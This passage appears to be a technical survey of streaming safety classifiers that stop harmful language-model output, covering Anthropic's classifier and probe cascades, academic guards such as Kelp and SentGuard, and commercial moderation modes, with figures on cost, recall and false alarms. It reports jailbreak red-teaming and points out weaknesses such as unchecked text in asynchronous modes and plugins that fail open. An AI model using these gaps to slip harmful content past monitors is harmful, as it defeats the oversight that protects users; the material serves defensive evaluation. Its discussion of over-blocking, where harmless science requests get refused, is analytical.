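HaloGuard 2.0, SCM, Qwen3Guard-Stream and StreamGuard are all separate language models that must process every token the generating model writes. Anthropic took the same approach in 2025 with Constitutional Classifiers, guards meant to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the 2026 successor, a probe checks all traffic, and a larger guard runs only when something looks suspicious. A probe is a small classifier that reads the generating model's activations, the numbers the model computes at each layer for each token. Since the model computes them anyway, the probe adds very little computation.

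### Training data from a list of rules

The "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The one for chemical weapons forbids help with producing or dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals, and permits school chemistry, the chemistry of cooking and descriptions of common medicines. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes how Anthropic's researchers turned such a list into training data:

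1. A version of Claude without safety training wrote requests for every category on the list, and then harmful and harmless responses to them.
2. Another model removed accidental refusals.
3. The researchers multiplied the examples by translating, paraphrasing and disguising them.
4. They added ordinary harmless text from contractors.

Developers can change the policy by editing the list and generating new data. Including examples from the permitted half of the list improved attack detection by over 40%, probably because the classifier learned more precisely where forbidden content begins.

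One classifier checks the prompt, and another checks the response without access to the prompt. The response classifier therefore can't use the shortcut found in HaloGuard, but it also can't detect when the prompt makes a harmless-looking response dangerous.

### A score or a written verdict

The output classifier is a Claude model with an extra output that gives a score after each token. The service stops the response at the first score above a threshold. In training, every prefix has the label y of the full response:

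loss = Σ_t CE(y, p_t) + λ L_next,

where CE is the cross-entropy and L_next is the usual loss for predicting the next token, which keeps the model from drifting too far during training. Li and colleagues tried the same labelling for SCM.

Anthropic's researchers adapted p_t to the trigger rule. If s_t is the score at token t, they used

p_t = (1 − ω) s_t + ω × (highest score so far),

and raised ω from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Suppose a safe response of 500 tokens gets a score of 0.9 at token 50 and low scores everywhere else. With ω at 0, the loss penalises the mistake once. With ω at 1, it penalises it 451 times, because the highest score stays at 0.9 until the end. This reflects how much damage one high score does in use. The researchers didn't start with ω at 1 because only the highest-scoring token would then have received a training signal, which can make training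 unstable.

In an appendix, the researchers compared this scoring design with a classifier that receives a description of the task along with the text and writes its verdict as the next word. The written verdict was more accurate for both prompts and responses, with a larger advantage for prompts. The researchers suggest this is because writing a verdict is closer to what a language model already does and because the task description helps. They chose the written verdict for the input classifier but kept the score for the output classifier because it made streaming simpler. The scoring classifier only has to read one more token to update its score, while a classifier that writes verdicts would need a new query for each prefix.

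### What the 2025 system cost

In the best-known test of Constitutional Classifiers, about 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find a universal jailbreak for a prototype. A universal jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it too strict for any real service.

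A later version, trained only to detect help with chemical weapons, was much more practical. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. It blocked 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for Claude alone. This version didn't go through the 3,000 hours of human testing, so the low refusal rate and the main red-teaming result come from different systems. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak of the first generation.

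The refusal rate is low partly because the subject is narrow, and most conversations have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The false alarm rate was 26% on graduate-level chemistry questions from the GPQA benchmark, compared with 1.5% on easier chemistry questions from another benchmark.

The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude, mostly because a second model had to read long prompts. In the sample used for the estimate, prompts averaged 19,323 tokens and responses 607, so the output classifier read about 3% of the tokens that the two classifiers processed. Scoring the response therefore accounted for roughly 0.7 points of the 23.7%. The estimate assumes that the output classifier reads each finished response in one pass, which uses hardware more efficiently than scoring tokens one at a time.

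Anthropic's researchers also checked whether the output classifier stopped responses too late. They cut off each response it had blocked at the point where it was flagged, then asked a language model whether the visible part was already harmful. It was in 117 cases, or 1.17% of about 10,000 attacks. The rate among responses the output classifier stopped must be higher, because the input classifier had already blocked some of the attacks.

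Even with a fast classifier, harmful text can reach the user if the surrounding software is slow to act. During the red-teaming, an error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after an alarm, and one report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found the error.

### A probe trained to ignore harmless openings

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first replaced the input classifier with one that reads the prompt and then keeps checking the response as it grows. This exchange classifier can judge an answer in the light of the question, but it cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair. To save computation, they developed a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

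z_t = W · ψ_t + b,

where ψ_t contains the activations from all layers at token t. A higher z_t means that harm is more likely. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues put the cost at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

The probe learns from one label per exchange, so Cunningham and colleagues had to prevent it from treating every harmless opening as half harmful. In training, they average z over 16 consecutive tokens, so that an isolated spike has less effect, and then weight the loss at each token by

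w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_k exp(z̄_k / τ),

where z̄_t is the average and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. Suppose the average is −4 (a 2% probability of harm) at 490 positions and +4 (98%) at the other ten. Those ten positions get 98% of the weight, with very different results for harmful and safe responses:

| Label of the response | Loss with equal weights | Loss with these weights |
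|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.94 | 0.08 |
| Safe | 0.10 | 3.95 |

With equal weights, the loss would push the probe to raise its score throughout the harmful response, and the ten false flags in the safe one would add little to the loss. The new weights let the probe score a harmless opening as harmless and penalise even a short false alarm heavily. In use, a running average that gives recent tokens more weight replaces the 16-token window because it needs only one stored number.

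Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks got past the probe. It did better than a small separate classifier and almost as well as a larger one built on Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so scientists would notice its errors more than one would expect from the 0.1% rate.

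### A cheap check that calls a stronger one

An inaccurate probe can still be useful if its alarm only triggers a second check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this design, called a cascade, to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images. A simple first check rejected the great majority of negative cases, and the system reserved heavier computation for the doubtful ones. In a guard that works this way, the false alarms that build up over hundreds of tokens lead to extra computation instead of interrupted answers, so developers can make the first check very sensitive.

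Anthropic's cascade works as follows:

1. The probe scores the exchange while Claude is writing.
2. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system passes the exchange to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. The system combines the two scores as 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

For example, a probe score of 2 corresponds to an 88% probability of harm, and a classifier score of −4 corresponds to 2%. The combined score is −0.7, or 33%. The final score still includes the probe's score because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Combining them stopped more attacks than using either alone, and more than combining two separate classifiers.

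The savings follow from how much traffic reaches the larger classifier. If running it on everything costs 1, then:

| First check | Cost of the first check | Traffic passed on | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Separate model, a third of the size | 0.33 | 10% | 0.43 |
| Probe | almost 0 | 5.5% | about 0.06 |

In the version with a small separate model, the first check uses over three quarters of the computation because it runs on everything. Replacing it with a probe cuts the total computation about eightfold, which matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. The reduction is about fortyfold compared with the single exchange classifier, but a factor of three of that comes from a newer second-stage model and better engineering. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

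The cascade saves compute but lowers recall, because harmful responses that the probe misses never reach the larger classifier. If the probe flags 95% of harmful responses and the classifier confirms 95% of those, the cascade catches about 90%.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems:

| System | Compute (2025 design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per million attempts |
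|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small model, then larger model | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then larger model | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the final system scored real exchanges without acting on the results. It would have refused 0.05% of requests. Anthropic announced this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the rebuilt 2025 design refused only 0.073%, so the new architecture reduced refusals by about a third. The two intermediate systems refused fewer requests than the final one, so the probe's clearest benefit is that it needs little compute.

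The evidence for better security is also weaker than the last column suggests. A serious weakness is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Attackers found one such weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. They would have found 3.7 on average at the rebuilt 2025 design's rate, and would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. No attack on the final system got answers to all eight questions at that level of detail.

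### Refusals depend on where the boundary is

The 0.05% refusal rate was measured on one list of forbidden content, and Anthropic has since used much broader lists. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it considered the model capable enough to help make biological weapons. The classifiers' wide safety margin meant that they blocked many requests that were almost certainly harmless. In August 2026, after rewriting the constitution and retraining the classifier, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer blocked biology requests in its tests. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

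When the classifier triggers, the service sends the request to a weaker model, Opus 5, instead of refusing it. After a false alarm, the user still gets an answer, but its lower quality matters for hard questions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56% when the safeguards intervened. On a test of longer tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% for those diverted to Opus 4.8, although the diverted tasks may also have been harder.

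Later progress on false alarms was uneven. Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but they triggered more readily than Opus 5's. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because it was more capable in cybersecurity.

### Kelp and ShieldHead

Anthropic's linear probe has no memory beyond its running average. Kelp, from a team at Alibaba, adds a small network that carries information from token to token. It compresses the activations from one layer and updates its memory s as follows:

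s_t = (1 − g) s_{t−1} + g ŝ_t,

where ŝ_t is a candidate based on the new token and the earlier memory, and g is a learned gate between 0 and 1. If g is 0.1, the memory changes slowly. If g is 0.9, the new evidence almost replaces it. Kelp then adds a step meant to anticipate rising risk by extending the latest change. In use, however, it extends the change by only 1/2048, so this step can hardly matter.

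Kelp has 20 million parameters and leaves the generating model unchanged. Li, Wu and colleagues found that it increased the time to generate 1,024 tokens from 22.68 to 23.10 seconds, or by about 0.4 milliseconds per token, which is fast enough to keep up with the generator.

The Kelp team tested it on StreamGuardBench, a benchmark they built with 268,000 labelled prompt-response pairs from ten open models. Each probe is tested on responses written by the model it protects, which is not the case in FineHarm. But each response has only one label, so the benchmark can't show whether an alarm came before or after the onset of harm.

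ShieldHead, an earlier probe with 92 million parameters, reads the generator's final layer. Li, Wu and colleagues rebuilt it for comparison, along with RoBERTa, a small separate language model. In the streaming test, one flagged token was enough to stop a response:

| Guard | WildGuard, finished | WildGuard, streaming | S-Eval, finished | S-Eval, streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelp | 84.6 | 83.3 | 92.8 | 92.5 |
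| ShieldHead | 58.5 | 33.1 | 85.3 | 72.9 |
| RoBERTa | 79.6 | 76.6 | 89.4 | 87.6 |

These are F1 scores, and Li, Wu and colleagues do not report false alarm rates. ShieldHead's scores suggest that its false alarm rate was very high. On MMSafetyBench, which pairs text with images, ShieldHead and two versions of another probe all had a streaming F1 of 71.0. On FigStep, a similar dataset, all three had 74.6. Identical scores from different probes are hard to explain unless the probes flagged practically every response. The trigger rule may be part of the reason, because ShieldHead was much better on finished responses and might have done well with a rule that required several flags. RoBERTa's results also show that probes that read the generator's activations aren't always better than a small separate guard.

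Another experiment lets us estimate the original Kelp's false alarm rate. Li, Wu and colleagues replaced every response that Kelp flagged with a refusal, which reduced harmful responses on WildGuard from 16.5% to 2.0%. If they used the same test set as in the table, Kelp's recall was about 88% and its false alarm rate was between 4% and 5%. This false alarm rate is lower than Garg and colleagues found when they rebuilt Kelp, but it is still far too high for a general chat service. Kelp could still serve as the first check in a cascade.

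Kelp needed both its memory and its training loss, which penalises a falling harm score, to classify responses well during streaming. On WildGuard, a simple probe had a streaming F1 of 49.8. Adding only the memory raised this to 50.9, adding only the loss lowered it to 41.2, and adding both raised it to 83.3. The memory alone was enough to reach an F1 of 84.3 on finished responses, so a probe that classifies finished responses well can still perform poorly during generation.

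### NExT-Guard without token labels

NExT-Guard uses a sparse autoencoder instead of training a classifier. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given token. Individual features often correspond to recognisable subjects, such as violence or privacy. Researchers have published sparse autoencoders for many open models, so a developer may not have to train one.

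To find useful features, Fang and colleagues need only examples with one label each. They record how strongly each feature j reacts at its highest point in each example, and calculate

s_j = (mean for unsafe − mean for safe) / (standard deviation for unsafe + standard deviation for safe).

A feature that averages 4 on unsafe text and 1 on safe text, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, scores 1. If the averages were 6 and 1 but the standard deviations were 8 and 2, the score would be only 0.5, because the feature's values vary more. NExT-Guard keeps roughly the 32 highest-scoring features. At each token, it multiplies each feature's current value by its score, adds up the results, and stops the response if the total exceeds a threshold.

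NExT-Guard had an average F1 of 84.3 on three datasets of responses, compared with 77.0 for the best other streaming guard, the 4B version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. But almost all of this lead came from one dataset:

| Guard | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | Aegis2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-Guard | 88.8 | 81.2 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 63.7 | 84.6 | 82.7 | 77.0 |
| Kelp | 54.0 | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.2 |

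NExT-Guard was worse on BeaverTails and about equal on Aegis2.0. Its features came from labelled examples in public safety datasets, so it may have learned a definition of harm specific to SafeRLHF. A more sensitive threshold could also explain the difference, since it would help most on a dataset where other guards miss many harmful responses. Fang and colleagues don't report how many safe responses NExT-Guard stopped, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

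In the timing test where SCM and Qwen3Guard-Stream tended to stop too early, NExT-Guard's alarms clustered around the first harmful token. Developers can also see which features caused an alarm, which helps them investigate false alarms.

The main version still requires running a second model, because it reads the activations of Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, a full-response guard that processes the conversation separately. In a smaller test, Fang and colleagues used the ordinary Qwen3-8B model instead, and F1 stayed between 80 and 85 with features from its middle or late layers. This suggests that a service running Qwen3-8B could read the features directly from the generator. However, they ran the test on plain text, without the special markers that separate turns in a real chat, because the markers can disturb the features. The method therefore still needs a test on a model that is answering users.

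### What a probe requires

Only somebody who runs the generating model can read its activations. Anthropic can attach a probe to Claude, but a company that uses Claude through the API cannot, and has to rely on Anthropic's safeguards or check the text with a separate guard. Developers who run open models themselves can attach their own probes.

Each new generator also needs its own probe, because activations have different meanings in different models. Training a probe is quick if the data exist. Kelp took about an hour on 9,000 examples. Collecting and labelling responses from the new model takes longer, and Li, Wu and colleagues tested whether other models' responses could replace them. For Qwen3-8B, responses from the closely related Qwen3-14B worked almost as well as its own. Responses from Llama 3.1 8B worked noticeably worse, especially in streaming, but a mixture from several models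 reduced the gap. Reusing responses saves labelling, but the probe still has to be trained on the new generator's activations.

Strong separate guards mostly do better in comparisons, though not by much. In the tests by Fang and colleagues, Kelp averaged 73.2, while the 4B Qwen3Guard-Gen averaged 78.0, the best score among guards that had the advantage of seeing complete answers. Anthropic's probe almost matched a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 at stopping attacks, but it wrongly flagged more harmless science. Such a probe is a reasonable first check for a provider that can run a stronger guard on one exchange in twenty. Using the probe alone would save the stronger guard's computation, but more of scientists' legitimate questions would be wrongly flagged.

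## SentGuard and commercial services: checking chunks before they are shown

Anthropic's cascade saves computation by running its larger guard on only a few exchanges. A service can also save computation by checking less often. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that checks once per sentence instead of once per token. The service holds back each sentence until the guard clears it, so users never see unchecked text. Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Alibaba also offer tools that check a response in chunks, but some of their settings show text before checking it.

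### One sentence ahead of the reader

SentGuard's software splits a response at commas, full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, so what Yu and colleagues call a sentence is often only a clause. In their latency test, the average response had 160 tokens in 16 chunks of about ten tokens each, and a check took 36 milliseconds on average. Suppose a model writes three such sentences at 50 tokens a second:

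| Time | Model | SentGuard | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 ms | writes sentence 1 | waits | sees nothing |
| 200–400 ms | writes sentence 2 | checks sentence 1 until 236 ms | sees sentence 1 from 236 ms |
| 400–600 ms | writes sentence 3 | checks sentences 1 and 2 until 436 ms | sees sentence 2 from 436 ms |
| After 600 ms | has finished | checks all three until 636 ms | sees sentence 3 from 636 ms |

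The user waits at the start, while the model writes the first sentence and SentGuard checks it. After that, the text appears one sentence at a time, at the pace the model writes it, and the response ends 36 milliseconds later than it would without a guard. If sentence 2 is harmful, SentGuard stops the response at 436 milliseconds. By then the user has seen only sentence 1, and the model has written about two tokens of sentence 3.

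This buffer weakens the case for predicting short harms such as threats, because the guard can check a whole one-sentence threat before the user sees any of it.

Yu and colleagues estimated the delay by replaying responses at different speeds. Pausing the model for each of the 16 checks would add 576 milliseconds to the response. Checking while the model writes reduces the delay to 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second, when the model takes 62.5 milliseconds to write ten tokens. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes a chunk slightly faster than the guard can check one, and the delay rises to about 100 milliseconds.

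These estimates assume that every chunk is of average length. A fast model generates a short chunk such as "However," in a few milliseconds, so the guard briefly falls behind. Code and lists may contain little punctuation, so a long stretch of text can stay hidden until the next comma. The splitter also doesn't treat decimal numbers specially, so it would cut "3.5 grams" after the 3.

Each check would probably take longer as the response grows, because SentGuard, a language model with 4 billion parameters, receives the whole response so far each time. Without reusing earlier computations, it would process a total of 1,360 response tokens (10 + 20 + … + 160) to check a 160-token response, and 50,500 to check a 1,000-token response. SentGuard writes its verdict as text, first the label "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe", then its evidence. The 36 milliseconds probably cover only the label, which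 is all the software needs to decide whether to show the sentence.

### Training on both sides of the onset

Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard on StreamSafe, a dataset they built with about 62,000 complete and partial conversations. Language models wrote safe and unsafe responses to the same or similar harmful requests, much like the matched pairs used for HaloGuard 2.0. The researchers added more ordinary conversations from the Aegis 2.0 dataset. The annotations mark the earliest sentence with unsafe content in each unsafe response, and the software cuts prefixes around that point. If a response has 16 chunks and the harm starts in the sixth, the training data include these prefixes:

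| Prefix | Label |
|---|---|
| A random length from one to four chunks | safe |
| The first five chunks | safe |
| The first six, seven and eight chunks | unsafe |
| The complete response | unsafe |

The five-chunk and six-chunk prefixes differ by only one clause but have opposite labels, which trains the guard to change its classification at the point where harmful content begins.

A safe response contributes only its complete text and one prefix of up to six chunks. SentGuard therefore gets no practice with the middle of a long safe response, where most of its chances for a false alarm would come. (The training set averages seven prefixes per conversation, more than this procedure can produce, so the published description may be incomplete.)

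Training starts with complete conversations and then adds the prefixes, with the loss

L = L_complete + λ L_prefix,

where λ is 4. Both terms are the usual next-token loss, applied to the text of the correct verdict. The guard's instructions tell it to judge only the response, although it can also see the user's request.

### Detection within k sentences

The main measure in the SentGuard tests is the share of unsafe responses that the guard flags by the end of the kth sentence:

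Detection@k = (1/|U|) Σ_{j∈U} 1[f_j ≤ k],

where U is the set of unsafe responses and f_j is the sentence at which the guard first flags response j. If it never does, f_j is infinite. Suppose a guard flags three of four unsafe responses, at sentences 1, 2 and 5. Detection within one sentence is then 25%, within two 50%, and within six 75%. Yu and colleagues also report the average sentence of the first alarm, which would be 2.7 here because it leaves out the miss.

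The count starts at the beginning of the response, not at the onset of harm, so premature stops score better. The false alarm rate is the only check on this, and it covers only responses that stay safe to the end.

On average over five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences and stopped 7.41% of safe ones. "Uncertain" verdicts counted as alarms. Performance varied considerably between the test sets:

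| Test set | Caught within one sentence | Within two | Within six | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 76.3% | 83.5% | 93.2% | 7.9% |
| SafeRLHF | 96.4% | 98.3% | 99.7% | 15.2% |
| XSTest | 89.7% | 92.3% | 100% | 4.6% |
| WildGuardTest | 83.5% | 88.7% | 94.4% | 4.5% |
| StreamSafe | 54.6% | 89.8% | 99.8% | about 4.8% |

Detection was best on SafeRLHF, but more than one in seven safe responses there were wrongly flagged. The average false-alarm rate of 7.41% doesn't predict how often a chat service would interrupt its users, because it gives each test set equal weight and all of them contain far more sensitive material than ordinary traffic.

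Yu and colleagues' results only weakly support their claim that guards that judge individual tokens are unstable and often raise false alarms. The 8B version of Qwen3Guard-Stream stopped 9.3% of safe responses on average, not many more than SentGuard, and it stopped slightly fewer than SentGuard on XSTest and WildGuardTest. SentGuard's clearer advantage is speed, since Qwen3Guard-Stream caught only about 70% of unsafe responses within two sentences.

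Training on prefixes seems to account for much of that speed. A version trained only on complete responses caught 61% of the unsafe WildGuardTest responses within two sentences, compared with 89% for the final version. On StreamSafe, the figures were 67% and 90%. Yu and colleagues say the improvement is more than a change of threshold because it persists at later sentences. But a more sensitive threshold would also catch more responses at later sentences, and the comparison doesn't include both versions' false alarm rates, which would be needed to rule this out.

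Model size made almost no difference. Versions built on four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters all caught about 90% of unsafe StreamSafe responses within two sentences.

### Reasoning shown before the answer

StreamSafe's responses include the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and the sentence count starts with the reasoning. General-purpose models given the same task flagged unsafe responses much later than SentGuard did. GPT-5.5 flagged 31% of them within two sentences and 89% within six, while Gemini 3.5 Flash flagged 20% within two and 77% within six.

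Two chunks are only about 20 tokens, and a model is unlikely to have given usable instructions that early. SentGuard's training labels treat everything before the first unsafe sentence as safe, so the annotations probably place that sentence near the start of most responses. A statement in the reasoning that the model intends to help with a harmful request may be enough to count as unsafe. GPT-5.5 may have flagged responses only once they contained something more concrete, in which case the two models were partly detecting different things.

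SentGuard also had the advantage of training on data from the same source as the test data. The researchers kept each conversation's prefixes within one split, which prevents direct leakage, but the unsafe responses may share a style that SentGuard learned to recognise. Comparing each alarm with the annotated onset would show how many came too early.

The reasoning in StreamSafe is also short. SentGuard stopped the unsafe responses after 9% of their tokens on average and saved about 164 tokens, which implies that a typical unsafe response had about 180 tokens, including reasoning. Models that reason about hard problems can write thousands of tokens, which would require hundreds of checks per response instead of about 18.

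### Full-response guards on unfinished reasoning

Yu and colleagues also tested several full-response guards on StreamSafe, running them both on complete responses and after every sentence. LlamaGuard3-8B had an F1 of 91.8 on complete responses, but when run after every sentence, it flagged 59.4% of the safe responses at least once.

The researchers do not report false alarm rates on complete responses, but the F1 scores limit how high these could have been. The test set has 517 unsafe and 683 safe responses. Even if LlamaGuard3-8B caught every unsafe response, an F1 of 91.8 would allow at most 92 false alarms, or 13.5% of the safe responses. During streaming it raised about 406. The same calculation for the other models gives:

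| Model | F1, complete responses | Highest possible false alarm rate, complete responses | False alarm rate, checked after every sentence | Caught within two sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 91.8 | 13.5% | 59.4% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | 95.3 | 7.5% | 45.4% | 52.0% |
| WildGuard-7B | 95.4 | 7.3% | 45.2% | 61.5% |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 91.0 | 15.0% | 27.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8 | 6.6% | 7.4% | 31.1% |

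For the first three guards, checking every sentence multiplied false alarms by at least four to six.

The extra chances for error from checking every sentence only partly explain LlamaGuard3-8B's false alarms on StreamSafe. It also checked every sentence on the other four test sets, but flagged only 10% to 15% of safe responses there. StreamSafe is harder because many of its safe responses reply to harmful requests and include reasoning. A model may describe what the user wants before refusing. A guard trained on finished responses had few training examples that stop before the refusal, so it may flag the description as the start of a harmful answer.

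GPT-5.5 avoided most of these false alarms on StreamSafe without special training for the task. It did much worse on BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, where it flagged 25% and 29% of the safe responses. A developer therefore has to test a guard on prefixes of the kind of text it will moderate, including the model's reasoning if users can see it.

### Amazon and Microsoft

Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that runs models from several companies, holds text back by default until it has been checked. According to AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows*, it checks the response every 50 characters unless the developer changes the interval. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives the same default for agents. Fifty characters of English are about 12 tokens, so its chunks are almost as small as SentGuard's.

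Bedrock's asynchronous mode sends text to the user immediately and checks it in the background. When the guard finds a violation, the service blocks only the text that follows. This mode can't mask sensitive information such as phone numbers, because masking has to happen before the user sees the text. AWS describes the default mode as more accurate because the guard scans every chunk before the user receives it, but this reduces the user's exposure to violations rather than the number of wrong verdicts.

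Frequent checks can overload a service. AWS describes a team of 15 programmers whose coding assistants started failing because their checks exceeded the service's request limit. A function of 5,000 characters needs 100 checks at the default interval but only five at 1,000 characters, the interval AWS recommends for code. If the service holds text back until it is checked, though, a model that writes 50 tokens a second takes about five seconds to fill the first 1,000-character chunk.

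AWS also suggests checking code only when it is complete or about to be saved, because unfinished code has not yet gone anywhere it could do damage. This makes sense for a password left in a program by mistake, but not for a chat with someone who wants harmful instructions, because they can use the instructions as soon as they have read them.

Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, has two similar modes. Microsoft's *Content streaming* doesn't give a buffer size for the default mode, which collects text in a buffer and releases it after checking. The alternative, Asynchronous Filter, shows each token immediately. Microsoft guarantees that the filter's signal will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the violating content and strongly recommends that applications act on it, for example by removing the text from the screen.

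At 50 tokens a second, 1,000 characters take about five seconds to appear, long enough to complete a threat or reveal somebody's address. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the filter's first result covers 991 characters of the response, all of which the service has already sent. If the filter detects copyrighted text too late, that text may also fall outside Microsoft's copyright commitment to its customers.

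The asynchronous filter reports how much of the text it has checked. A developer could use these reports to hold back text until the filter has checked it. This would prevent users from seeing unchecked text, but it would bring back the delay that the mode is designed to avoid.

### NVIDIA and Alibaba

NeMo Guardrails is a software library that developers can use with a guard of their choice. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives a default chunk of 200 tokens. Each check also includes the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, so the second check covers tokens 151 to 400. A sentence that crosses the boundary is usually complete in one of the two checks. But if the first 100 tokens explain what a recipe is for, the second check doesn't include that explanation. SentGuard avoids this problem by rereading the whole response.

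By default, NeMo Guardrails shows each chunk before checking it. According to NVIDIA's documentation, it collects a full chunk of 200 tokens before passing any on, so at 50 tokens a second a user would wait four seconds and then see unchecked text. Developers can have it check each chunk first, which adds the guard's running time to the wait. NVIDIA's example of a cautious configuration does this with chunks of 300 tokens, which take six seconds to fill at the same speed.

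Alibaba Cloud lets developers choose the segment size. Its *Solution for stream-based content moderation of large model outputs* describes two methods. An application can send every N characters as a separate segment, or it can send the latest N characters each time X new ones arrive. The second method allows short waits while still giving the guard context. For instance, with N at 500 and X at 50, the guard would check the latest 500 characters each time 50 new ones arrived.

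Alibaba Cloud offers a fast version of its guard that checks a segment in under 100 milliseconds, but recommends it only for the first method. Normally, the application displays a segment after it has passed. If a later segment fails, the application stops the model and withdraws any harmful text already on the screen, or replaces it with a prepared reply. Withdrawing text can correct a mistake that became clear only with more context.

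Alibaba Cloud's *AgentScope integration guide* describes a moderation plugin for AgentScope, a framework for building agents. By default, the plugin checks text every 300 characters. Consecutive segments overlap by about ten characters, so a phrase such as "how to make" isn't split between two checks. If a call to the guard fails, the plugin lets the text through. An outage could therefore switch off moderation without users noticing, and Alibaba Cloud advises developers to set up alerts.

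Alibaba Cloud's AI Gateway, which passes requests between applications and models, checks responses only once they are complete. *Enable Guardrails in AI Gateway* explains that turning on response checks converts a streaming response into a non-streaming one, so the user has to wait for the complete answer.

### What frequent checks cost

Request limits also restrict how small the chunks can be. Alibaba Cloud's *Multimodal real-time moderation API integration guide* sets a limit of 50 text requests a second for each customer. A model that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 200 characters of English. At that speed, the limit allows about 75 simultaneous responses if each is checked every 300 characters, but only 12 if each is checked every 50 characters.

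Checking can also be expensive. Alibaba Cloud's *Text moderation for streaming output from a language model* gives the example of a service that generates 10,000 tokens a second, where the model costs about 207,000 yuan a month. Checking every 200 tokens adds 97,200 yuan a month, and checking every 500 adds 38,800. These figures are for the cheaper of two guards. The other, designed for language models, costs twice as much per check, so using it every 200 tokens would cost almost as much as running the model.

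The example lists a much cheaper prepaid plan, at 33,300 yuan a month, for checks every three to five tokens. However, the plan covers 1,000 checks a second, which at 10,000 tokens a second is one check every ten tokens. Checking every three to five tokens would take two to three times the capacity and cost 67,000 to 111,000 yuan a month.

### Settings without error rates

The documented settings differ mainly in how long the user waits and whether the text appears before its check:

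| Service and mode | Default chunk | Time to fill it at 50 tokens a second | Shown before its check? | Stated delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock, synchronous (default) | 50 characters | 0.25 seconds | No | No figure |
| Amazon Bedrock, asynchronous | No separate figure | – | Yes | No figure |
| Azure, default | No figure | – | No | No figure |
| Azure, Asynchronous Filter | No buffer | – | Yes | Signal within about 1,000 characters |
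| NeMo Guardrails, default | 200 tokens | 4 seconds | Yes | No figure |
| NeMo Guardrails, checking first | 200 tokens | 4 seconds | No | No figure |
| Alibaba Cloud, streaming solution | Chosen by the developer | – | Normally no | Under 100 milliseconds per segment with the fast version |

None of the four companies publishes a false alarm rate or recall alongside these settings. A customer who changes Bedrock's interval from 50 to 1,000 characters can calculate how many fewer requests the change will require, but not how many more harmful responses will get through or how many fewer safe ones the service will stop. The customer could not predict this from an F1 score for complete responses either. On StreamSafe, Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen and GPT-5.5 scored within half a point of each other on complete responses, but one flagged 45% of the safe responses during streaming and the other flagged 7%.

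## Calibrated alarms: bounding how often safe responses are stopped

A customer who wants a guard to stop at most 1% of safe responses can work out the right setting from a sample of safe responses, since the vendor's documentation won't give it. The two main methods are to accumulate evidence until it reaches a boundary and to find a threshold that few safe responses ever cross. Both limit the false alarm rate over a whole response, however often the guard checks it. The developer fixes that rate and accepts the resulting recall and delay, whereas the cost-based rules for time series weigh errors against delay.

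### Wald's test

The first method goes back to *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945), which introduced the sequential probability ratio test for quality control in factories. After each observation, the test updates a likelihood ratio:

ratio = P(observations so far | harmful) / P(observations so far | safe).

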